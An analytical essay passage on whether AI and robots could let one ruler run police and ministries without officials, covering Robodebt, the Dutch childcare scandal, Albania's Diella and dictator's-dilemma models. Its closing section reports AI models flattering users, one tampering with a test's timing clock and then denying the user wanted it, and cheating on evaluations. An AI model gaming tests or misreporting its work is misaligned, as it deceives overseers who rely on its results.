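China's government seems to want such enforcers. Valentin Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) describes the country's present surveillance system as corrupt, costly and labour-intensive. It says the Communist Party wants a system that needs little human participation, with AI working through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. In the Spanish translation, *El estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), Weber forecasts that robots will move from supporting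 police officers to detaining dissidents themselves. This is evidence of ambition in a state with more surveillance experience and a larger electronics industry than almost any other. Even so, the Party has hired companies to watch online opinion because the job is so technically demanding, according to *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) in the Journal of Democracy.

Replacing policemen with machines also gives other people a chance to shirk or disobey. A technician can skip an inspection, and a foreign supplier can stop sending parts.

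### What one police robot needs

A robot that patrols a street has to recharge every few hours, so it needs a grid, or a generator and fuel. Its joints, batteries and sensors wear out, so it needs a workshop, spare parts and someone or something able to fit them. It needs chips to see and move, and it may rely on a data centre to compare faces, plan patrols and coordinate it with other machines. The data centre needs power, cooling, network links and replacement hardware. Putting more of the computing inside the robot reduces its dependence on the network, but every robot then needs better chips.

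Of these needs, electricity looks like the smallest problem, as long as the grid works. Suppose a ruler wanted 500,000 robots, about as many as the people who work in Britain's armed forces, police and prisons. If each drew 500 watts on average, together they would need 250 megawatts, less than one large power station produces. Replacing them would be much more demanding. If each lasted five years, the ruler would need 100,000 new ones a year, or about 270 a day. With one technician for every 20 robots, maintenance would take 25,000 people, a small group with a good deal of bargaining power. The figures for power use, lifespan and technicians are guesses, and robots that worked round the clock might do the same job with a quarter of the numbers.

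A ruler could stockpile robots before a quarrel with suppliers. But if a fifth of the remaining machines failed each year and nobody could replace them, the force would fall to half its size in a little over three years. Stripping broken robots for parts would slow the decline somewhat. Older armies coped better with isolation because soldiers can eat local food and rifles can still fire after decades in storage.

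Few countries could make all the parts for police robots, drones and AI data centres themselves. Factories in Taiwan produce most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. China dominates the production of lithium-ion battery cells and of the rare-earth magnets in small electric motors. A police robot may not need the best chips, and a simple drone can run on ordinary commercial ones, so a ruler with modest aims would have more suppliers. But the most capable AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips in data centres.

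Brooks argued in 1999 that this spread of production would make conquest less profitable. An invader could once take over nearly everything needed to build cars by seizing a country with a car industry. By the 1990s, the engine, body panels and transmission might each come from a different country. A conqueror who held only the transmission factory could build plants for the other parts, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad, but each option would cost money. Firms elsewhere would also tend to stop relying on the captured factory, for fear of confiscation, war damage and sanctions. Brooks thought that even captured machines might lose much of their value without the workers trained to run and service them.

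His argument concerned foreign conquest, and a ruler who seized his own country might keep more of its contracts than a foreign conqueror would. Some governments would probably be willing to sell such a ruler robots. He would then depend on their continued goodwill, much as a ruler who rents AI services depends on the provider, and a supplier who controlled the software updates might have unwanted influence over his police.

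Holding power through automated force therefore requires some governing, though the amount varies a great deal. A ruler who imports the machines needs something to sell, a port, a way of paying foreigners, a power supply and a few thousand technicians whom he treats well enough to keep. He could neglect schools, pensions and most hospitals and still have a working police force. A ruler who builds the machines at home before robots can do all the work needs mines, refineries, chip factories and colleges to train the people who run them. Much of this is skilled work, which is hard to obtain through threats.

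## Running the ministries with AI

Germany could not govern occupied France without officials. A ruler who wanted to do without them would have to automate the office work of government. About 1.2 million people do that work in Britain, and following one claim through the system gives a fair idea of what they do.

### A disability claim from start to finish

Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a disability or long illness. Claimants get points for the help they need with each of twelve activities, such as preparing food, washing and moving around. Those with enough points receive a weekly payment.

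A claimant fills in a long form and sends medical evidence. A health professional working for a contractor assesses her, often by telephone, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions decides how many points she gets. If the claimant disagrees with the decision, she must ask the department to look again before she can appeal to an independent tribunal, which usually consists of a judge, a doctor and someone with experience of disability.

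The table divides up the work. Its entries are judgements, and the second column includes some tasks that current AI could do but the department still leaves to people.

| Step | Software | Someone on the spot | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Drafts text, estimates costs | Not needed | Who deserves help, and how much to spend |
| Application | Takes details, checks identity, matches records | Helps people who can't manage a phone or a form | Whether to accept a late claim |
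| Evidence | Summarises medical records, spots gaps | Examines the claimant or sees how she manages at home | Whom to believe when accounts conflict |
| Decision | Adds up points, drafts reasons | Not needed | Whether she can do a task "safely" |
| Payment | Calculates and pays | Rarely needed | Whether to suspend payment during a check |
| Appeal | Sorts papers, finds similar cases | Hears claimants who want to appear in person | What the rule means in a case its drafters didn't foresee |
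| Correction | Recalculates, finds others affected | Traces people who don't answer letters | Whether to recover money or compensate |

Most of this is desk work. Building permits require more site visits, because an inspector should see the foundations before the builder pours the concrete. Photographs and drones could replace some visits, although a dishonest builder could keep defects out of the pictures.

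Officials use discretion at every step. Under the PIP rules, a claimant counts as able to do an activity only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as she needs to and in a reasonable time. Suppose a woman with epilepsy can cook without trouble almost every day, but would be badly burned if she had a seizure over a hot pan. The department used to treat an activity as unsafe only if harm was more likely than not. In 2017 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, ruled that officials must also consider how serious the harm would be. The department then had to review old claims.

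Software could have applied either reading consistently, and a good AI system might have pointed out the problem with the first years earlier. But somebody still had to choose between them, and the second cost more.

### How well AI does office work

The British government published two evaluations of Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, in 2025. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 civil servants used it for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Staff in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, which had 1,000 licences, also reported saving time, mostly on writing and summarising, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the department had become more productive.

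People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, so the second finding probably deserves more weight. But both trials took place in late 2024 and tested an assistant that helps an official write an email, so they are weak evidence about AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own.

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software firm and tested agents on 175 tasks in programming, finance, personnel and administration. In a 2025 update, the best agent finished about 30 per cent of them. Current models are far more capable, so that score is out of date, but one of the failures is still instructive. An agent that could not find the right colleague on the firm's chat system gave another user that colleague's name. In a benefits office, a similar shortcut could produce a complete file about the wrong person.

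METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best model's figure was about an hour. The latest figures are many hours, but METR considers the longest ones unreliable because its set has too few tasks of that length. An official needs perhaps an hour or two to decide a disability claim, so task length no longer looks like the main obstacle.

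Reliability matters more here, because a benefits office can't get half its cases wrong. In the 2025 tests, the model that completed hour-long tasks 50 per cent of the time could reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about fifteen minutes. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work, where a program can check the answer, and don't include dealing with a frightened claimant who leaves out the most important fact. Even an office that was right 99 per cent of the time would make 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, although human officials may well make more. The tribunal that hears PIP appeals overturns the department's decision in most of the cases it decides.

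AI can probably do a large part of the paperwork already, and it may be able to do the rest of the desk work fairly soon. Governments have handed over much less than that.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them entirely free of corruption. That would have transferred real power to Diella, because choosing a contractor involves considerable discretion, which Albanian officials have often been accused of selling.

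Rama also described Diella's job more modestly. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

A year after Diella's appointment, the head of the Public Procurement Agency told reporters the project was still in development. Officials had barely finished drafting the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). The government had never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition took that question to the Constitutional Court.

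In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the event, describes a digital file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers. Diella would oversee drafting specifications, calculating price limits and evaluating bids, but people would still make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella, and promised that losing bidders could check the whole process by hand.

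In the same speech, Rama defended what his government had done without AI. By his figures, contracts that officials negotiated directly, without advertising them first, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in 2025. If that is right, ordinary rules and human officials had already removed much of the scope for this kind of favouritism.

The agency that built and runs Diella is under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director and her deputy but had not indicted anyone. The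 suspect tenders did not cover Diella's development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used the system for fraud.

Diella doesn't seem to have awarded any contracts, so none of this tests whether AI can award them well. It does show how many other decisions surround the one a machine makes. Whoever writes the specification can favour a bidder before the evaluation starts, and threats against rivals can reduce the number of bids. Having machines write the specifications too would prevent that favouritism, but stopping the threats would still take police work.

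### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the correction step of a benefits case. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to look for people it had overpaid in welfare by comparing the income they had reported with tax office records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

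Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and correctly claims a benefit in the other half. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed it. She gets a demand for A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

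Recipients then largely had to show that the debt was wrong. Some could not respond because of disability or distress, and the government passed some debts to private collectors, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A Melbourne woman told Michael West Media that the welfare agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. The official inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

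Robodebt needed no AI, since clerks could have made the same mistake by hand, though more slowly. Members of the first-tier appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each ruling settled only one case, and the government continued to use it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and in 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

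Finding out who was responsible took much longer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with legal powers, issued 180 orders for documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses before it reported in July 2023. It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to SBS, one had misled another department in 2015 while it prepared the budget proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, and recommended no criminal charges.

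The government had expected the scheme to bring in A$1.7 billion. According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, refunds, cancelled debts and compensation have come to about A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human officials did more of the damage in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they qualified. In 2013, after a gang used Bulgarian residents to defraud the benefits system, politicians demanded a tougher approach. Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency. They often demanded the whole year's allowance back from parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the costs. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

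A self-learning model helped to choose the targets by scoring applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For part of the time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory in 2020 and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The regulator also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held data on the second nationality of 1.4 million people, which it had no right to keep.

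The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered and offered each of them at least €30,000. The number of recognised victims later rose to around 40,000.

Australia's court eventually stopped Robodebt, but the highest Dutch administrative court, the Council of State, made matters worse for years by upholding the all-or-nothing recoveries. It reversed its position in October 2019. The National Ombudsman had given the first official warning in a 2017 report on the treatment of 232 families. A lawyer for some of the parents kept pressing their cases, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal documents, and two members of parliament refused to accept the ministry's answers. In its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government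 resigned in January 2021.

### Who would find the mistake under a single ruler

In both countries, the people who exposed the failure could act without permission from whoever had caused it. A judge could rule against the government, a reporter could publish a leaked memo, and a member of parliament could keep asking questions. They were still slow, and Robodebt lasted about three years after public criticism began.

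A single ruler could ban all of this, and many have. But a ruler who wanted his benefits office to work might allow appeals against it while forbidding appeals against the police. The problem is mistakes whose results he likes. Australian ministers wanted savings and Dutch ministers wanted to look tough on fraud, so both governments had reasons to ignore evidence that they were harming innocent people. A single ruler would have the same reasons, and nobody could force him to correct the mistake.

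AI would improve some things. Obedient software would have no career to protect by misleading an ombudsman, and it could keep a complete record of every decision, so an inquiry would not need 180 orders for documents. The ruler could have one system run the ministry and another look for its errors. This would probably correct a plain mistake, such as a wrong bank account number, better than the tribunals and auditors of most countries do, though whether the ruler's reports would be accurate in general is a separate problem.

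Machine inspection would work much less well for a bad rule. If the ruler ordered the ministry to average people's incomes, an inspector that checks whether the ministry carries out his orders will report no problem. To flag the rule itself, it would need another standard, such as a law the ruler has agreed not to override or the claimant's account of what happened to her. The ruler could supply such a standard, but he could also withdraw it once it became a burden to him.

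Scott Veitch (2025) goes further in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, arguing that autonomous AI is escaping the reach of law altogether, because it has no legal personality and cannot be deterred by punishment, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies. If machines obey the ruler, this seems too strong in his case, since he can change their instructions without proving anything in court. The claimant is in a worse position, because she can't change the instructions and may have nobody to sue.

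### 480 decisions a day

The ruler could try to do the checking himself. If he slept eight hours a day and spent the other 16 deciding cases, at two minutes each, he would decide 480 a day, or about 175,000 a year.

Robodebt affected more than 440,000 people, and a ruler who spent two minutes on each case would need two and a half years to look at them all once. British tribunals receive well over 100,000 social security appeals a year, which would take him at least 208 days. The papers in one disability appeal often run to more than a hundred pages, so in two minutes he could read little more than a summary. Each example covers only one kind of dispute in one department. Albania has about 2.3 million people, and its ruler could give each of them two minutes about once every thirteen years.

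Presidents and prime ministers don't decide these cases either, because they delegate nearly everything. AI could make delegation easier by sending the ruler only the cases that need him. If the ministries made ten million decisions a year and referred one in a thousand, he could decide the roughly 27 cases a day in under an hour, so his time would not be much of an obstacle.

He could also sample decisions to check how the ministries were doing. If 1 per cent of decisions were wrong, 480 randomly chosen files would contain about five errors, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. He would miss most rare errors. If a fault ruined one claimant in 20,000, it would ruin 250 people among five million claims, but a day's sample of 480 files would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including one of them.

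Both methods depend on someone recognising a bad case. A false Robodebt debt looked like any other debt, with an income, a formula and a total. A system built to refer unusual cases would not have picked it out, and a ruler who sampled the files would have found the arithmetic correct. The payslips that proved the debt wrong were often in the claimant's house. An elected minister can miss such cases too, but claimants, lawyers and reporters can force them on her attention, while the ruler sees them only if his system is designed to find them.

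### Whether machines could learn what the ruler wants

Since the ruler can't decide most cases himself, he has to give the machines goals. Suppose he orders them to cut disability spending by a tenth without hurting anyone who really needs help. These aims may conflict, and the machines must then decide what counts as really needing help. Or suppose a flood destroys a province's medical records, and the order doesn't cover whether to pay people who can no longer prove their condition.

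Defenders of the near-zero-headcount argument can fairly reply that officials also have to guess what their superiors want, usually from a few speeches and a hurried meeting, and that officials have interests of their own. An AI system could study everything the ruler had written or decided, and ask him to decide test cases, choosing those where it was least sure of his answer. At 480 cases a day, it would have 14,400 examples after a month, far more than any permanent secretary gets from a minister. It would probably predict his decisions in ordinary cases better than officials do.

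The system would also need to detect when the ruler had decided carelessly, since his answer to the 480th case of the day might differ from his answer to the first. It would have to recognize when he changed his mind, and tell him when two of his orders conflicted. It would also have to handle the many subjects on which he has no wishes. Hardly anyone has a view on how close to a gas main a builder may dig, for example, and an engineer's guess would be better than the ruler's.

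For such subjects, the machines could use expert knowledge and treat the ruler's wishes as limits on what they do. Most of the state might then run on technical standards he had never read. This would work well as long as the standards were good. He would be in charge in that he could change any standard, but he would seldom know which ones to change.

Learning the ruler's wishes accurately doesn't guarantee good decisions, either. A machine that had learned what Australia's government wanted in 2015 might well have built Robodebt. A better system would predict what the ruler would want if he understood the consequences, which for Robodebt included the suicides and the A$2.4 billion. Checking such predictions is slow, because someone has to explain each case to him thoroughly before his answer counts as evidence. At two hours a case, he could get through eight a day.

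## What the ruler can know

A ruler needs to know what people think of him and plain facts about the country, such as how much grain is in the barns. He depends on his subjects for their opinions, and rulers have usually depended on officials for the facts. Both groups have reasons to mislead him, and fear gives them more. AI could help a great deal with the facts but much less with opinions, although a ruler who only wants to stay in power may not need to know what people think.

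### What subjects hide

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu gave a speech from a balcony in Bucharest condemning unrest in another city. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and earlier crowds in the same square had cheered him, but this one jeered. Video of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to introduce an argument by the economist Ronald Wintrobe. He argued that the more threatened people feel, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease the ruler, "the less the dictator knows what they are really thinking", and the more reason he has to feel insecure. In this dictator's dilemma, the repression that protects a ruler also keeps him from knowing how much protection he needs.

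Another economist, Timur Kuran, called the underlying behaviour preference falsification, which means saying in public what is safe rather than what one believes. It hides people's opinions from one another as well as from the ruler, so revolts can start with little warning. Suppose 100 factory workers all dislike the regime. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is out, another once two are out, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. The first protester then brings out the whole factory. But if the worker who would have joined one protester waits for two instead, the first protester stands outside alone until the police take him away. Opinion in the factory is almost the same in both cases, and the ruler could not tell which one he faced even if every worker answered a poll honestly. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised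 almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

Rulers can learn about their subjects in several ways. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. Rulers can also censor selectively. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), China's central government has continued to get information from the internet while stopping people from using it to organise. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, and found millions that discussed protests, strikes or explicit allegations of corruption. A government that reads such posts learns a good deal about its subjects' grievances and its own officials.

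### When ignorance endangers a ruler

Repression also makes revolts easier to stop, so Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Gehlbach and his co-authors built a model to find out which effect is stronger.

In the model, the ruler is popular with probability p, and neither he nor the opposition knows whether he is. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets a show of support, and an unpopular one gets it with probability q, which rises with repression because more people pretend to support him. The ruler can then mobilise his security forces, which guarantees that he survives but lowers his payoff, by less in a more repressive state. If he doesn't mobilise, the opposition can challenge him, and he falls if he is unpopular. Challenging him lowers the opposition's payoff by k, and taking power raises it by 1.

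After a show of support, the probability that the ruler really is popular is

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

The opposition stays at home if the chance that the ruler is unpopular, 1 − P, is no greater than k. The table uses invented numbers, with p = 0.4 and k = 0.3. The fourth column is the value of certain survival minus the cost of mobilising.

| Repression | q | P | Value of mobilising | Outcome after a show of support |
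|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.1 | The opposition believes it and stays at home, so the ruler need not mobilise |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.4 | The ruler gambles on being popular, the opposition challenges, and he falls 43% of the time |
| High | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.8 | The ruler mobilises, whether or not there is a threat |

The ruler faces the dilemma when repression is high enough for the opposition to doubt that the cheering is sincere. He doesn't face it when repression is low, because people's support is believable, or after an open show of discontent, because everyone then knows he is unpopular and he mobilises. Ceauşescu seems to have been in the middle row.

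A partly rigged election can help such a ruler. In the moderate case, he could arrange to win whenever he is popular and also 57 per cent of the time when he isn't. The opposition would still find a victory just convincing enough to stay at home, but only because he could have lost, and his chance of survival would rise from 57 to 82 per cent. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in the published version of their paper that managing information this way can lead a ruler to choose more repression.

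Automated force would bring the fourth column close to 1 in every row, because if obedient machines patrolled anyway, mobilising them would take almost no extra resources. The ruler could keep them permanently mobilised without ever finding out whether anyone liked him. This largely answers Wintrobe as far as staying in power is concerned.

Iran's government badly misjudged the public, or at least failed to deter it, but stayed in power by using human forces. Jason Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how it installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, and how the cameras failed to prevent protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. By their account, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

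But the ruler in the model cares only about keeping power and what it costs him, and he has no clinics to run. A ruler who wants mothers to bring their children for vaccination needs to know why they stay away. He will not learn that from a permanent mobilisation, which may well be the reason.

### Two false harvests

Officials can mislead a ruler even about things that are easy to count. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farms, local officials competed to report record harvests. Some had ripe rice plants moved from several fields into one to impress visitors. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later accepted that it had been about 200 million.

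The state then took grain from the villages as if the reports were true. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state collected about 67 million, two-fifths of the crop. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao, who dismissed him. After that, few officials wanted to report a shortage.

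Many people knew the truth, including everyone who had helped to move the rice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on why dictators make disastrous decisions, cites the Great Leap as a case where better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop the policy. In its model, repression gives the dictator more to lose, so he chooses advisers more for loyalty than for competence and makes more mistakes.

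Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, tries to describe mathematically how false reports build up over time. Let v be the gap between actual output and the plan, and e the part of that gap that advisers conceal. The ruler sees only v − e, and corrects what he sees:

dv = −α(v − e) dt + σ dW

Here α is how quickly he corrects a deviation, and the last term stands for random shocks such as bad weather. Putkaradze assumes that e can only get worse. An adviser who suddenly told the truth would have to explain why things seemed to have deteriorated overnight, and could hardly admit to having lied.

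Suppose, for example, that advisers hide another 0.1 million tonnes of shortfall every month, that α is 0.5 per month, and that the weather is always average. Reported output soon settles at 0.2 million tonnes above the plan, so the ruler keeps easing off. After five years, real output is 5.8 million tonnes below the plan, while reported output is still 0.2 million tonnes above it.

Putkaradze fits the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, using the difference between official figures and low Western estimates. According to the fit, advisers became wary of adding to their lies once the error reached about 1.6 million tonnes, or 2.5 per cent of the harvest. This is weak support for the model, because he took three parameters from earlier in the paper rather than from the data, and chose the size of the random shocks to match the scatter in the data, which guaranteed some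 of the agreement. Many other models would also fit a short series with a rising trend. The official figures were also propaganda for the public, so their gap from the Western estimates doesn't show what Stalin believed, although Putkaradze cites historical work arguing that Stalin did not know the true figures during the famine of 1932–33.

The instability comes mostly from the assumption that lies never shrink, and Putkaradze finds that the system becomes more stable without it. He recommends that a dictator let advisers take back false statements without punishment, but admits that this sounds utopian in a real dictatorship. It would be much easier with machines, because a ruler has little reason to resent a program for correcting last month's figure, and a program has no family at risk when it does so.

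### Training on frightened people

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether machine learning can show a ruler what his subjects won't say. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that it faces an "authoritarian data problem", in which repression makes people hide what they think and so removes useful information from the data that AI learns from.

Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes the design of Yang's study. Yang took 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the Covid pandemic, before companies had to censor certain posts about it, so the writers had less reason than usual to hold back. He also obtained the software that a Chinese social media company used to judge which posts were politically sensitive, which let him see what the company would have removed. He could then simulate different levels of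 self-censorship and preference falsification in the data and measure how well AI trained on the result could do the censor's job.

Accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell most in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views and used language that was rare in the AI's training data. Adding more posts of the same kind barely changed accuracy, according to Farrell. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the Chinese government could not delete them, improved it significantly, but the AI was still much less accurate than one trained on the full set of uncensored posts.

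The experiment measures how well AI recognises forbidden posts, which is different from knowing what a population thinks, and Yang simulated the fear rather than observing it. The experiment also predates today's language models, which are trained on text from around the world, so a ruler who uses one already has much of the outside data that Yang had to add.

Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that outside data will not be enough, because people on Chinese platforms use puns and coded phrases that differ from the language of Chinese speakers abroad. He says human censors therefore still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. He also says AI cannot censor ideas it has never read, and gives the example of the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022. This seems to underestimate current models, which could probably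 work out why a crowd was holding up blank paper, though they would have had more trouble predicting a month earlier that the crowd would form.

Propaganda is another difficulty because it ends up in the training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled media can shape what language models produce. Yang explains in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that small changes to the training data were enough to change the answers to political questions systematically. Fortune (2026) reports that the same researchers audited models with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than in English.

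The volume of official text helps to explain this. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia with government backing, has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. A ruler who asks a locally trained model what his people think may instead get an accurate summary of what his own newspapers print.

He could learn a lot from behaviour instead. Machines could read private messages and detect who hoards food, moves money abroad or stops turning up for work, all of which are harder to fake than an opinion. But this surveillance would make ordinary polling nearly useless, since nobody would believe a promise of anonymity from a government that reads everyone's messages.

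### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction has a limit that better technology cannot remove, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police take an interest. A low threshold flags many innocent people, which wastes the police's time and makes enemies, while a high one misses people who are plotting. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening before sensitive dates and loosening after a backlash, as China did when it suddenly dropped its Covid controls in December 2022.

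One example is China's health code, a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. A red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings after a corruption scandal, and local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

The Henan case damaged trust in the codes, but it doesn't illustrate the calibration dilemma well, because the problem was officials misusing the system for their own purposes, not a threshold set too low. Machines that obeyed only the ruler would not have allowed this misuse unless he had ordered it.

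Their case rests mainly on arithmetic. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate for both threats and innocents. On average it catches 9.9 of the ten, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a threat.

The arithmetic depends heavily on the error rate, however:

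| Innocent people flagged | False alarms | Real threats caught | Share of list who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. But more processing power might well reduce the error rate, and then the result would be entirely different. The dilemma therefore holds only if nobody can reduce the error rate below some level.

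They give two reasons to expect such errors. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data that goes into it. Machines that report directly to the ruler would remove much of the distortion by officials. People would still adapt, though leaving a phone at home helps less if the street has cameras, and not carrying one may itself look suspicious.

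Kuran's factory suggests a better reason, which is that many of the people a ruler would like to identify have not decided to do anything. Whether the hundredth worker protests depends on what the other 99 do, so until they act he may have made no decision for surveillance to detect. A system might get extremely good at finding a group that is already buying explosives but remain poor at predicting who will join a protest next spring.

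Automated investigation would help with the false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human analysts can't keep up with the alerts. At two hours each, 10,000 alerts would take one analyst 20,000 hours, or about 11 years at typical American working hours. A ruler with thousands of AI investigators could check them all in a day.

The ruler may not even want to clear the people on the list. The dilemma assumes that wrongful arrests harm him. If he arrested everyone on the list in the first row, he would detain about 1,010 innocent people for each real threat, which would make sense to him if he thought one missed plotter did him more harm than all those wrongful arrests. A ruler who needed engineers, taxpayers and nurses would find the arrests very damaging, particularly as they would create new enemies. If only 1 per cent of the 10,000 later became dangerous, he would have 100 new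 threats in place of the original ten. A ruler who lived on mining income and was protected by robots might accept the harm, and lower the threshold until the list included almost everyone he had reason to fear.

### Machines as reporters

AI looks much more useful against lying officials. Satellites can estimate the size of a crop before harvest, and sensors can weigh every truck that leaves a farm. Even without sensors everywhere, a ruler could send machines to weigh the contents of 400 barns chosen at random. If the amount in each barn typically differed from the average by about half, the sample would give an estimate of the national stock within about 5 per cent of the true figure. That would be accurate enough to expose a report of 375 million tonnes if the real figure were 200 million.

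AI systems that report to a ruler also have no careers or family business interests to protect, so in principle they lack the motive that led Mao's officials to lie. But training can produce similar behaviour without any fear. Developers reward answers that people rate highly and work that scores well on tests, and a system can earn those rewards by flattering people or cheating on the tests.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. A ruler could easily repeat the mistake. If he trained a system on hundreds of his own decisions a day, it would learn what he wanted done and also which reports he liked to read.

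METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, has found models cheating on its tests. In June 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3, when told to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the clock that timed the program. When asked afterwards whether the user had wanted this, the model answered no all ten times. In June 2026 METR again reported cheating, this time by the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider the resulting measurements robust. A model that cheated in this way at a health ministry might shorten the waiting list by removing every patient who missed a telephone call.

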